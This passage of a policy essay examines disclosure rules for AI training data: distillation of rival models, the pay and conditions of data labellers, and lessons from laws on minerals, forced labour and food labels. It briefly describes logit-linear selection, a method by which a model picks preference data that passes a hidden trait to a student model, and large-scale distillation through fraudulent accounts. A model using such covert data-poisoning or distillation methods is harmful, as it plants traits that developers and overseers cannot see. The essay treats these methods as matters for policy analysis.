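A model can also influence data that it didn't write. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, which starts with an existing set of preference comparisons. The researchers give a model an instruction such as "You love owls" and measure how much this increases its preference for the winning answer in each pair. They keep the pairs with the largest increases and train a student model on them. In some cases, the student acquires the preference for owls.

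In SHP, one of the datasets they used, Reddit users wrote the answers and voted on them. A developer could therefore truthfully describe pairs that a model selected from SHP as human preference data, and the template's synthetic-data field would probably not cover that model. A better question would be whether any model wrote, rated or selected the data.

### Distillation without permission

Companies have a strong reason not to name the source model if they used it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

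Some of this activity was for preference training. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against written criteria. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought coding and other skills useful for AI agents. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

OpenAI made a similar accusation in a memo to a US House committee. It said that DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its access restrictions, according to *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation,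 according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The US government has sided with the American companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that an official advisory of 8 September named six companies. The article adds that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

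Few of the accused companies appear to have answered in detail. Alibaba had not responded to Chen and Zhang when they published, and Moonshot did not reply to a request from CyberScoop in July. Most of the public defence has come from others. Tian Feng, former head of the Chinese AI company SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also called the practice widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

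Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and says that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about permission, which the source model's name alone would not settle, so a disclosure form should also require the terms on which the developer obtained the model's answers.

Anthropic says it identified the companies it accused with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners. Such records can show who collected Claude's answers, but not which model a company later trained on them. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House accused it of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’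 Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to a lack of evidence.

### Would companies name the model truthfully?

The EU already requires companies to name the models they used to generate synthetic data, so a company that used Claude without permission would have to admit it, lie or answer vaguely. An admission could lead to a lawsuit or sanctions.

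Suppose that admitting the truth would cost a company an amount $H$, and that a false answer, if discovered, would cost $H$ plus a fine $F$. If the chance of discovery is $p$, lying costs more on average only when

$$p(H+F) > H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{H}{H+F}.$$

If $H$ is €50 million and the fine is €15 million, the chance of discovery has to exceed 77%. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine of 3% is €300 million, which lowers the threshold to 14%. The rule is therefore much more likely to make a large company answer honestly, or decide not to use the model at all, than a start-up with little to lose.

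Discovery is also becoming harder. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that developers can buy conversations with American models from third parties. The model's owner may then see only an ordinary customer's account. The buyer may not know where the conversations came from either, so even an honest disclosure could be wrong. A disclosure law should therefore require developers to ask their vendors which models produced the conversations, and to disclose when a vendor doesn't know.

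Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies making the accusations, have so far given vague answers in their own EU summaries too. They may well have had permission for any outside models they used, but their summaries don't show it. Regulators would have to demand names from them too, or the rule would look like a tool against their competitors.

There is some evidence that a company can choose not to distil rivals' models. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress. But the ban came years before the US threatened sanctions and before the EU's template existed, so it doesn't show that a disclosure duty would have the same effect.

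A duty to name the model could still be useful if some companies lied, because account records that now support only a breach-of-contract claim could also help prove that a company had made a false statement to a regulator. This would be most useful when the model's owner had detected the copying before the new model was released, as Anthropic says it did with MiniMax.

Regulators could get more honest answers by letting companies name the source model confidentially. Companies would risk less by telling the truth, because the model's owner would not automatically find out, and auditors could still test for inherited faults. But confidential disclosure would deter copying less than public disclosure, so legislators would have to decide whether they care more about tracing faults or protecting developers whose models others copy.

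## Working conditions of data workers

Developers have disclosed very little about the treatment of data workers, and most of what the public knows comes from workers, leaked documents and lawsuits. The best-documented case is OpenAI's work with Sama, a San Francisco company that employed data labellers in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME magazine, is based on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four anonymous workers.

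### What Sama's workers did for OpenAI

From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, some of which described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers labelled them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector of toxic text, which it built into ChatGPT. A disclosure law would therefore cover this contract only if it applied to the data used to train safety filters, as well as the examples and preferences used to train the chatbot itself.

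The workers and Sama gave very different accounts of the job.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; managers repeatedly refused one worker's requests for individual sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

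The workers' figures imply that they had two to four minutes for each passage, which could be more than 1,000 words long, while Sama's figures imply nearly eight. All four workers said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to it.

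If the law had required OpenAI to describe these conditions, the company would probably have asked Sama and published something like the right-hand column. Publishing the contract price would have been even more misleading. OpenAI agreed to pay $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also had to cover its offices, benefits, supervisors and quality checks.

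### Courts and unions

The main Kenyan lawsuits since then are about people who moderated Facebook for Sama, not about OpenAI's contract. But they raise the question of whether a technology company is liable for how a vendor treats its staff, which matters just as much to data workers. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over working conditions, and another 185 moderators later challenged their dismissal. Some of them said they watched horrific content eight hours a day for about $414 a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. The 185 are seeking $1.6 billion, DW reports.

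Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. At an early stage, a Kenyan judge held that Meta was the moderators' true employer, partly because they worked in its software. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that the labour court postponed its rulings in February 2026. Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) reported that the court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators in April.

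*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that in November The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. That month, TIME (2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, and blamed lawsuits. A worker with a claim against a vendor in liquidation has a strong reason to want to know who the client was.

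Workers have also organised. More than 150 moderators who worked on Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI projects formed a union in May 2023, according to *Kenya*, a timeline from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for people who train AI. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court has since confirmed that outsourced workers can join unions and benefit from collective agreements. But if a union doesn't know who the client is, it can negotiate only with the vendor, which may have little control over its own budget.

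### From developer to worker

A developer typically writes the instructions and agrees on a price with a vendor. The vendor recruits workers directly or through a subcontractor and divides the job into tasks, often under a code name. Confidentiality terms can apply at every step. The developer's contract may forbid the vendor to name its client, and the worker's contract may forbid any discussion of the tasks. Workers then can't complain to the developer, and journalists or researchers studying a particular model can't easily find the people who rated its answers.

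Google hired the outsourcing company GlobalLogic to provide raters in the United States. GlobalLogic employed some directly and found others through staffing agencies. WIRED reported in 2025 that experienced raters earned $28 to $32 an hour if GlobalLogic employed them and $18 to $22 for the same work if an agency did. A single average for Google's American raters would hide that gap. GlobalLogic had recently laid off more than 200 people from the project, some of whom had been campaigning over pay and conditions. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions, much as OpenAI had said of Sama.

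Many data workers have no employer. Scale AI's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers and clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. In December 2024 a former worker sued Scale AI in California, alleging that it misclassified workers as independent contractors, who generally have no right to a minimum wage or overtime. In May 2025 another worker brought a similar case against Surge AI, one of OpenAI's suppliers for WebGPT. If courts agree with these workers, the vendors will have to keep records of hours and wages, which would make a labour disclosure much easier to compile.

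Freelancers may also have to accept close monitoring. The privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in four EU countries in October 2026. It alleges that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers, including some that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone could turn the recorded data into a video of the whole work session. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejects the allegations and says it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator has found that Scale AI broke the law.

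A high hourly rate doesn't necessarily bring security. Katya, the unemployed writer who worked for Mercor, saw an advertisement from another company, Crossing Hurdles, for writing work at $45 an hour or more. According to 凤凰网, Mercor required a background check and monitoring software on Katya's own laptop. Katya enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good, but the project stopped after two days and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. Katya had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Most of the workers in the article used false names because they feared retaliation.

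Some of the most detailed accounts come from research by the workers themselves. The Data Workers' Inquiry, led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli, pays data workers to investigate their own workplaces. In one of its reports, Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan worker, describes posing as several invented people in intimate online chats under a confidentiality agreement. Asia came to suspect that the conversations were training AI companions but could not confirm it. In the US, the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* documents low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and a lack of mental health protection. These projects include people whom developers rarely mention, but the participants are not a random sample, so readers can't infer from them how common each problem is.

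### Do poor conditions make worse data?

The evidence is mixed on whether bad working conditions produce bad data. If they do, developers have a commercial reason to improve them, and customers have a reason to read a labour disclosure even if they don't care about the workers.

The clearest concern is that workers use chatbots to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 people on Amazon's crowdwork platform, Mechanical Turk, to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. People paid by the task earn more per hour if a chatbot does it for them. In a later experiment, the same researchers and their colleagues found that asking workers not to use chatbots, and making it harder to copy and paste, roughly halved chatbot use from about 30%. Neither study varied pay, so they don't show whether paying more would have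 had the same effect.

Other experiments did vary pay. Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher rates led crowdworkers to complete more tasks but not to do them more accurately. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses for good work improved proofreading and spotting differences between pictures, but not transcribing handwriting or audio. They concluded that money improves work when extra effort can produce a better answer. By that reasoning, it might help a rater checking the facts in two long answers, but not one judging which of two jokes is funnier.

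Rushed work can still produce accurate labels when the tasks are simple. Krishna and colleagues (2016) showed workers images and short texts at a speed the researchers expected to cause mistakes, then combined several people's responses statistically. For tasks such as deciding whether a picture contained a dog, this often gave accurate labels about ten times as fast as the usual method. Other tasks take more reading and checking. The Guardian reported in 2025 that one of Google's raters had their time limit for a task cut from 30 minutes to 15, although they had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words. Combining several ratings is less likely to help with that kind of task, because raters in a hurry may all miss the same plausible error.

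Distance from the developer can also affect data quality. One of Sama's workers was unsure whether to label an ambiguous story as sexual violence and asked OpenAI's researchers, but the document that Perrigo saw records no reply. OpenAI had worked much more closely with InstructGPT's contractors. Workers who don't know the client's name can't ask it such questions directly.

None of the experiments tested how the labels affected a finished chatbot, and most took place on crowdwork platforms, where workers stay for minutes rather than months. The results give developers some reason to pay for careful work, especially on difficult comparisons. But they also suggest that a developer can get good data from badly treated people if it checks the work and collects enough ratings. A law to protect workers therefore shouldn't depend on better conditions saving developers as much money as they cost.

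### What a labour disclosure would contain

The Foundation Model Transparency Index already gives companies credit for some information about data workers' pay, location and protections. A legal duty could require the following for each country and type of work:

- how many people did the work, and whether they were employees or contractors
- how many companies stood between them and the developer, and whether the vendor could subcontract further
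- the lowest and median hourly pay after compulsory deductions, and an independent estimate of the local living wage
- the share of working time that was unpaid
- how many people saw disturbing material, and how many used counselling or refused a task
- how workers could complain to the developer without going through the vendor.

Whether a company pays a living wage can depend on which hours are counted. Suppose the imaginary company Larkfield pays its declared minimum of $5 an hour in Kenya. An annotator who rates answers for 40 hours a week earns $200. If the annotator also spends 10 unpaid hours on compulsory training and waiting for tasks, the real rate is $4 an hour. If the local living wage were $4.50, Larkfield's pay would be above it when only rating time is counted, but below it when all 50 hours are.

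The choice of benchmark also matters. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) reports that a job at Sama's delivery centre paid about $301 a month, roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Perrigo reports that the junior labellers on OpenAI's project took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, less than the $1.52 minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi. These figures cover different groups of workers, but a company could choose whichever comparison suited it. The law should therefore specify the source of the living-wage estimate.

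Pay below a living wage can still be better than the alternatives. Vota describes a randomized trial that economists ran with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more than the comparison group, while those who received only the training earned no more. These results are good evidence that the jobs were valuable to the people who got them, though not that the jobs were safe. They are also a reason to be careful about any rule that might drive the jobs away.

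Developers should disclose how many workers used counselling, not just whether it was available. Sama and its workers agreed that counselling existed but disagreed about whether anyone could use it. A statement such as "Twelve of 36 workers attended an individual session" would have been far more informative than "Individual counselling was available". Numbers this small could identify people, so the developer might have to give figures for small teams only to a regulator.

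The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, is a partial precedent. It requires digital labour platforms to give authorities information such as the number of people working through them, their contractual status, their average income and the intermediaries involved. But it applies to work done in the EU, so it wouldn't cover an annotator in Nairobi, and the information doesn't show which AI model the work was for.

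### Would disclosure help the workers?

Developers may object that a labour disclosure would identify their vendors. The disclosure need not name vendors publicly, although listing a country with only one large vendor might identify it. Clients most fear a rival seeing their work. Fortune (2025) reported that when Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI in 2025, OpenAI moved to phase out its work with Scale, and the deal raised concerns that Meta could learn about competitors' development. Publishing data workers' wages would not have increased that risk.

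A more serious objection is that developers may respond to bad publicity by ending contracts. In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers that they were labelling intimate footage from users of Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people undressing and having sex. This was important information for those users, but Meta ended the contract less than two months later (The Next Web, *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*). Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people. The publicity may not have been the reason Meta ended the contract, since Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards, which Sama disputed.

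Sama cancelled its project for OpenAI eight months early, after OpenAI asked for images that included some illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Workers said their managers also blamed an earlier TIME investigation into Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work without their $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that the project had been "a way to provide for our families."

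A disclosure duty on every developer would at least remove the advantage of moving from a vendor in the news to one nobody had investigated. It would not stop a developer from moving to a country where the local living wage is lower, or from replacing people with AI feedback, which involves no wages to report. Legislators who want to protect existing jobs would also need other rules, such as a minimum notice period or severance pay when a client cancels a large contract.

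Developers could also publish reassuring figures that nobody checks. Sama called itself an "ethical AI" company and reported that 85% of its former workers were still working or studying. Vota notes that the figure came from a type of survey with a response rate of only 32% among former workers sampled in a 2016 audit. If the response rate was the same for Sama's figure, the survey confirmed that 27% of the people sampled were working or studying, and the true share could have been anywhere from 27% to 95%.

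Workers could easily check some of these claims if they knew which developer had made them. The law could require vendors to tell workers the client's name after a project ends, and show them the pay and conditions the developer had declared. It would also have to override any confidentiality clause that covered pay, hours or safety. Most private-sector employees in the US have a legal right to discuss their pay with colleagues, but independent contractors, whose work is less secure, generally don't. An annotator who can compare Larkfield's declared $5 with a payslip will notice a false figure, but may not report it if the vendor can stop sending tasks the next day.

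## Disclosure laws for minerals, forced labour and food

Most training-data disclosures date from 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the European and Californian rules will change how developers obtain ratings and example answers. There is more evidence about older laws, which for more than a decade have required companies to disclose where their minerals come from, what they do about forced labour among their suppliers, and what is in their food. Some of these laws changed what companies bought or sold, though not always as legislators intended.

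Shen and colleagues describe three gaps that can make a disclosure law fail. In a specification gap, the required information doesn't serve the law's purpose. In an enforcement gap, nobody makes companies disclose or checks that their disclosures are true. In an impact gap, the information is adequate and accurate but nothing improves, perhaps because readers can't understand it or because every product on sale has the same fault.

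### Tracing minerals to their source

Congress passed section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to reduce the money that armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo earned from mining. A company whose products need tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold must ask its suppliers where the metal came from. If it may have come from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries, and not from scrap, the company must investigate further and report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company that buys minerals that financed an armed group must report it, but the law doesn't penalise the purchase, as Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*.

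Most companies that investigate where their minerals came from can't confirm the source. From samples of filings, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 67% of these companies could not do so in 2015 (GAO, 2016), 53% in 2022 (GAO, *Conflict Minerals*, report on 2022 filings) and 62% in 2023 (GAO, final *Conflict Minerals* report, 2024). The 2022 and 2023 estimates could each be off by up to ten percentage points, so the apparent rise between them may be chance. Only 15% of the companies that investigated in 2023 could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not.

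Minerals are hard to trace largely because supply chains are long. Nearly all companies send questionnaires to their suppliers, but some suppliers don't reply, and others list the sources for everything they make instead of just what the customer bought. If each supplier passes on a usable answer 80% of the time, a company five links from the mine will get a complete answer 33% of the time ($0.8^5$), compared with 64% for a company two links away. An AI developer is usually two or three links from the people who rate its model's answers, so tracing should be much easier for it than for a phone maker.

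Smelters are the best place to check minerals. There are few of them, and once they have melted the ore, nobody can tell from the metal where it was mined. Auditors therefore visit smelters and publish lists of those that buy responsibly. But smelters treat their source countries as commercially sensitive, so some audit programmes disclose only a risk category, or a single list that combines the source countries of all the smelters they cover. This protects the smelters' secrets, but a phone maker can buy from an approved smelter and still be unable to name the country where the ore was mined.

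Tracing has been expensive. In a letter urging President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cite a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. That is about $545,000 and 4,600 hours per company if the estimate covered the roughly 1,300 companies then filing each year.

### Did the rule help people in Congo?

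GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. Violence also spread around small gold mines, and in an average affected territory with gold mines, the monthly chance of a violent event was 43% to 95% higher than before the law. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, but several academic studies found that the law did harm. Bloem (2023), whose work GAO cites, found that the number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in the study fell by 42% to 51%, and suggested that some who lost their jobs joined armed groups.

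Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*. They found that after companies began filing in 2014, conflicts in the mining regions of Congo and its neighbours fell by about 35% relative to other regions. Within eastern Congo, conflicts fell where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, but there was weak evidence that they increased where gold mines were common.

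Much of the disagreement probably comes from the studies' different starting points. GAO started in July 2010, because companies began to react as soon as Congress passed the law. Two months later, Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces for half a year, so GAO's estimate may include the effects of the ban. Baik and colleagues measured what changed once companies had to file. Both findings could be right if the sudden loss of buyers did great damage at first, and certified supply chains later made three of the four minerals less profitable for armed groups. The fourth, gold, is easier to smuggle, and most of Congo's goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule doesn't cover.

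The evidence that the rule changed what companies bought is stronger. Baik and colleagues found that companies whose filings were downloaded more often were more likely to shift towards certified smelters. More companies also bought from a smelter once it was certified. Bad publicity might have caused both the downloads and the shift, but the result is at least consistent with companies worrying about their reputations.

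Some companies seem to have protected their reputations by avoiding the region. The House Financial Services Committee's letter quotes a Rwandan official who told Congress that the market had become "Africa-free" instead of "conflict-free". The letter's signatories want American companies to compete with China for these minerals, so they have reasons to emphasise the rule's failures. But the rule did make buying from ten countries more trouble than buying from anywhere else. A law that required extra paperwork only for ratings from Kenya could likewise lead companies to avoid Kenyan annotators, even those with good employers. Requiring the same disclosures for every country would prevent this.

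### The label that the court struck out

The SEC's rule originally required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the rule but held that this requirement violated the First Amendment because it made companies confess that their products were ethically tainted. The court confirmed its decision in 2015 and held that the lenient *Zauderer* test did not apply, because the reports were not advertising. That reasoning would help xAI in its challenge to California's training-data law, but the decision doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit.

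The decision also greatly weakened the audit requirement. SEC staff responded that companies no longer had to describe their products in these terms, and needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". Hardly any company now has a reason to do so. In 2023, only seven of 1,017 filers included an audit. A law on preference data should therefore not make an audit depend on whether a company uses a phrase such as "fairly paid", because a court might strike out the phrase or companies might avoid it.

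In 2017 the SEC's staff also stopped recommending enforcement action against companies that skipped the investigation and the full report. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026* describes this policy as still in place. But most companies still attach the full report, according to *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray. People in the industry told GAO that companies do this because of market pressure and fear of losing business. The enforcement gap that Shen and colleagues describe therefore matters less when large customers want the information themselves.

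### Forced labour: a statement or a ban

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act has required large retailers and manufacturers to describe their efforts against slavery and trafficking since 2012. Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires a similar annual statement from companies with a turnover of at least £36 million. A company can comply with either law by stating that it has taken no steps.

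An independent review for the UK government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of eligible companies were not complying with the Modern Slavery Act at all. The government could ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but the Act set no fine for failing to publish one.

The California law is similarly weak but appears to have done some good. The accounting researcher Guoman She found in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* that companies covered by the law investigated their suppliers more, and that the suppliers' human rights performance improved. The effects were stronger for companies under pressure from campaign groups and socially conscious shareholders. Maciá (2023) points out in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* that few other studies have tested whether supply-chain disclosures put pressure on companies, so the California finding deserves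 some weight but isn't conclusive.

Both laws require companies to disclose their policies rather than their suppliers' working conditions. Under a similar rule for fine-tuning data, a developer could comply by publishing a code of conduct for vendors without disclosing what any worker is paid. A requirement to disclose the lowest hourly wage would be harder to satisfy with a policy document.

Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, US customs officers presume that goods made even partly in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, and the importer must provide clear and convincing evidence that they do not. A shirt importer that can't trace its cotton can't bring the shirts into the country, whereas a phone maker that can't trace its tin only has to say so in its filing. Customs officers have stopped thousands of shipments under this law. The Act gives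 companies a much stronger reason to trace their suppliers, although they can still sell the rejected goods in other countries.

A similar rule for preference data would be hard to apply at a border, because datasets are downloaded and models may be sold as online services. A government could instead refuse to buy a model unless the developer proved that nobody had worked on it under coercion. This would work better for forced or child labour than for low pay, because legislators would first have to set a minimum acceptable rate. A ban also punishes developers who don't know the working conditions behind their data, so it would be harsh for old or open datasets whose creators kept no payroll records.

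### Nutrition labels and sesame

People who want disclosure for AI often compare it to nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues think this is a poor model because American regulators rarely check whether the labels are accurate. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products in a random sample were mislabelled for vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sample. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

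Competitors can fill some of this gap. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, to sue Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. A jury later sided with Coca-Cola. AI developers may likewise be the best-informed critics of each other's statements about distillation. They are much less likely to challenge a rival's statement about wages, especially if they use the same vendor.

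Stricter enforcement can also backfire. Since January 2023, American food makers have had to label sesame as a major allergen. Some bakeries make products with and without sesame on the same equipment, and stray seeds in an unlabelled loaf can lead to a recall or a lawsuit. Bakeries can't use a "may contain sesame" warning as a substitute for proper cleaning, but they can avoid that risk by adding a little sesame to every loaf and listing it as an ingredient.

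Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling*, searched a database of American food products for such changes between 2017 and 2024. More than 95% of the products that ever contained sesame contained it throughout. Of the rest, 240 products gained sesame and 182 lost it. About 59% of the additions came in 2023, and nearly 70% were in breads and buns. The database doesn't record why companies changed their recipes. But at least five companies have publicly admitted adding sesame or another allergen, according to *Have a food allergy?* from CSPI, the consumer group that first petitioned for sesame labels.

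Shen and colleagues use sesame to illustrate the impact gap. The sesame case also shows that closing the enforcement gap can widen the impact gap, because the bakeries changed their recipes to avoid penalties they took seriously. An AI developer could respond to a strict rule in the same way. If it risked a fine whenever an annotator secretly used a chatbot, it might declare that all its ratings "may include AI-generated judgements" and stop trying to prevent chatbot use. The law could discourage this by requiring the developer to report what share of the ratings it had checked and how, and by not fining it for cheating that a reasonable check would have missed.

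### Restaurant grades and trans fat

Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the A, B or C grade from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

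Later research did not support the health benefit. Daniel Ho, one of Shen's co-authors, and two colleagues repeated the analysis in 2019 with better data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. Ho (2012) had already found that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, and that New York's grading system diverted inspectors from serious hazards to disputes over grades.

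Their criticism shows that a higher score may not mean a cleaner kitchen, not that restaurants ignored the grades. Inspectors can become more generous when a bad grade would drive away a restaurant's customers, and an auditor paid by a data vendor would be under similar pressure. A pass-or-fail certificate for vendors could easily end up like San Diego's grades, while a figure such as median hourly pay would still show differences between vendors.

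Trans-fat labels have a better record. Since 2006, American food makers have had to state the amount of trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of food labels from several countries and found that labelling was associated with 64% less trans fat in products, but only 9% less salt. Publicity, lawsuits and local restaurant bans encouraged the same change, so labelling can't explain all of it. The American rule also let companies round anything below half a gram per serving down to zero. The FDA eventually banned the main source of artificial trans fat.

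Trans fat was unusually well suited to disclosure because the label gave one number, lower was always better, and manufacturers had other oils to use. Salt is harder to remove without customers noticing a difference in taste.

### Who would act on a disclosure about ratings?

Few ordinary chatbot users would read a statement about preference data. Its most likely readers could do quite different things with it.

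| Reader | What they could do | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Choose another model, or write conditions into the contract | The same facts from every developer |
| Regulator | Demand corrections, investigate or fine | Access to vendors' records, and a legal standard to judge them by |
| Journalist or researcher | Compare companies and expose false statements | Enough detail to find the workers |

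Business customers are the most promising audience for disclosure, because their questions largely kept companies reporting on conflict minerals after the SEC stopped enforcing much of the rule. A hospital is more likely to change models over who rated the medical answers than over what data workers in Nairobi were paid. But many large companies already publish statements on forced labour, and they could ask an AI developer the same questions they ask a uniform supplier.

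The answers would be comparable only if every developer used the same definitions, for example by counting unpaid training time when calculating hourly pay. California's training-data law sets no standard format, and Shen and colleagues recall that critics called the state's privacy disclosures, which also lacked one, "functionally useless". The EU's template has a standard format, but its open text boxes undo much of the benefit.

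Auditors could check data vendors as they check smelters in mineral supply chains. A few large vendors supply many developers, so one audit of a vendor's payroll could serve all its clients without revealing which project belonged to whom. But in 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used mineral tracing scheme had let minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, pass as approved. Data vendors could similarly avoid scrutiny by moving work to subcontractors whom the auditor never visits.

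Penalties have to be large enough that companies can't ignore the duty to disclose, as many did in the UK, but developers shouldn't fare better by giving a vague answer than by admitting a gap. Regulators could accept "we don't know" only for older ratings, much as the EU does for older models, and fine developers who give that answer about later contracts. Companies that file conflict-mineral reports have had no such cutoff, and after ten years most still report that they can't determine where their minerals came from.

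Disclosure changes little if buyers have no better option. Shen and colleagues make this point about pre-training, where nearly every developer collects as much of the web as it can. Customers may face the same problem with preference data if all the leading models depend on the same few vendors. But developers could pay labellers more, and this may be cheap. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, so raising the labellers' take-home pay by a dollar an hour would have added about 8% to the contract price, before any extra tax.
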